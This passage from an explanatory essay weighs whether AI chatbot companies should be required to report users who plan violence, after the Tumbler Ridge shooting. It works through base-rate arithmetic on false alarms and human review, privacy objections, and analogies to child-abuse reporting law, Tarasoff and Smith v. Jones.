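Only about one alert in 11,000 then concerns a real planner. Nobody knows the true rates, so it helps to vary them:

| Change in the assumptions | Planners flagged per week | Innocent people flagged per week | Innocent people per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
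| None | 108 | 1,200,000 | 11,000 |
| Detection falls to 50 percent | 60 | 1,200,000 | 20,000 |
| One planner per million users | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 1,100 |
| False alarms fall to 0.001 percent | 108 | 12,000 | 110 |
| One planner per million and 0.001 percent false alarms | 1,080 | 12,000 | 11 |

Catching every planner would hardly help, because the software would find 120 instead of 108 and still flag 1.2 million innocent people. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of all alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one user in 11 million. That would be hard to achieve, because novelists, worried parents and people making dark jokes also write about killing.

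Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Reviewing 1.2 million alerts a week at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, the work of 2,500 full-time employees. If the reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and recognised 80 percent of the real planners, the company would refer 86 planners and 12,000 innocent people to the police, or about one planner in every 140 referrals. If a second team checked those cases equally well before they went to the police, the company would refer 69 planners and 120 innocent people, so more than a third of the people referred would be planners.

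The second result is too optimistic, because both teams read the same words and would tend to make the same mistakes. The gain also has a drawback, because the two teams and the software would together miss 51 of the 120 planners. Strangers would also have read the private conversations of more than a million innocent people every week, even if the police never heard of them.

If 20 million people in Canada used the chatbot each week, the software would raise 20,000 alerts, too many for a national police force to look into. One round of review would produce about 200 mistaken referrals, and a second would leave two, few enough in either case for the police to look into.

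Software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and people had then read it. According to the plaintiffs, two of them wanted to call the police. The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending every raw alert to the authorities, but a much weaker one against reporting an account that trained reviewers consider dangerous.

### Should companies have to report?

American law mostly lets companies decide whether to report a user to the police. A company normally may not disclose a user's conversations without a judge's permission, but it may do so in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, as The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) explains. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that this leaves companies without clear guidance and the public dependent on their whims. It proposes a duty modelled on the federal law that requires online services to report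 child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible.

That law is an imperfect model. Software can often recognise an abuse image by matching it with one that investigators have already seen, but whether a sentence is a threat depends on who wrote it and why. The law also doesn't require companies to search for the images. If it did, American courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, who generally need a warrant to search. A duty to report violence probably couldn't require searches either. Companies would then have a reason not to look, unless another rule, such as Bill C-34's crisis protocols, made them.

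Geist opposes a reporting duty. He wrote in March that making companies liable for failing to report users would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely (Geist (2026)). He warned that such proposals would revive the fears of surveillance that had forced the government to rethink an earlier online-harms plan (Geist (2026)). In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compared such monitoring to Google monitoring people's emails and reporting on them, which he said few people would want.

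OpenAI already scans conversations, and a duty to report would make it hard to stop. A company that decided to scan less, or to encrypt chats so that its staff couldn't read them, would have to justify that decision after the next attack. Many people also tell a chatbot things they would never put in an email. Some of them have violent thoughts that they want to talk about but will never act on. If they expect a visit from the police, they may keep quiet, just as nuclear workers may hide an illness for fear of losing their access.

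Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* and the article on *Unpublished* that companies lack the context to recognise a real threat, and that a legal duty would make them report too much, as banks do when they file reports to protect themselves. In the calculation above, if reviewers who feared a fine dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms instead of 99 percent, the first round would report 120,000 innocent people to the police each week instead of 12,000.

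A mistaken report can also be dangerous. Futurism notes that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and get armed police sent to that person's house. Readers it quotes object that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. In Canada, the campaign group JCCF (2026) says a separate bill would let police obtain subscribers' details on reasonable suspicion instead of the stricter standard of reasonable belief. A report from a chatbot company could easily meet the lower standard.

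These objections are strong against a duty to report every disturbing conversation, which hardly anyone in the debate wants, but weaker against a narrow duty. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, after a person has reviewed them. Companies would have to publish their policy for such cases and follow it, and there would be no general monitoring. They would keep discretion over conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal.

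Geist's alternative, more transparency, would be useful with or without a duty to report. Bruno observes that the public can't tell whether a safety system works if nobody outside the company may examine its threshold. OpenAI's resistance to the privacy commissioner suggests that transparency will have to be compulsory. Companies could publish how many accounts they flag, review and refer to the police, and how many referrals the police found useful, a figure banks have been waiting years to get for their own reports.

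### What therapists must do

In 1969 a student at Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Fortune (2026) reports that most American states now recognise some version of this duty, and describes the same logic as appealing for AI companies, since they too may have special knowledge of a threat and be able to share that knowledge.

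Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, makes this argument in court. He says ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar, McIntyre reports. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

OpenAI's reply may succeed in court, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. The difference between what a therapist knows and what the company knows matters more. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, has met them, knows their history and can ask another question before reporting a threat. The company has a text from one of a billion strangers and may not know whether the name on the account is real. California has also narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, so someone who writes about shooting people without saying whom or where might not trigger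 it.

The hardest word to define in all of these rules is "imminent". Eight months passed between the closing of the account and the attack, so a rule that requires a report only when violence is about to happen could have let OpenAI stay silent again. The NYU proposal uses the same word. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had told a psychiatrist in confidence that he planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan, and explained that a threat can be imminent without a date if it is clear and serious enough to create a sense of urgency. A reporting duty with that definition could cover a school shooting planned months ahead and still exclude the far larger number of people who are only angry, curious or writing a story.
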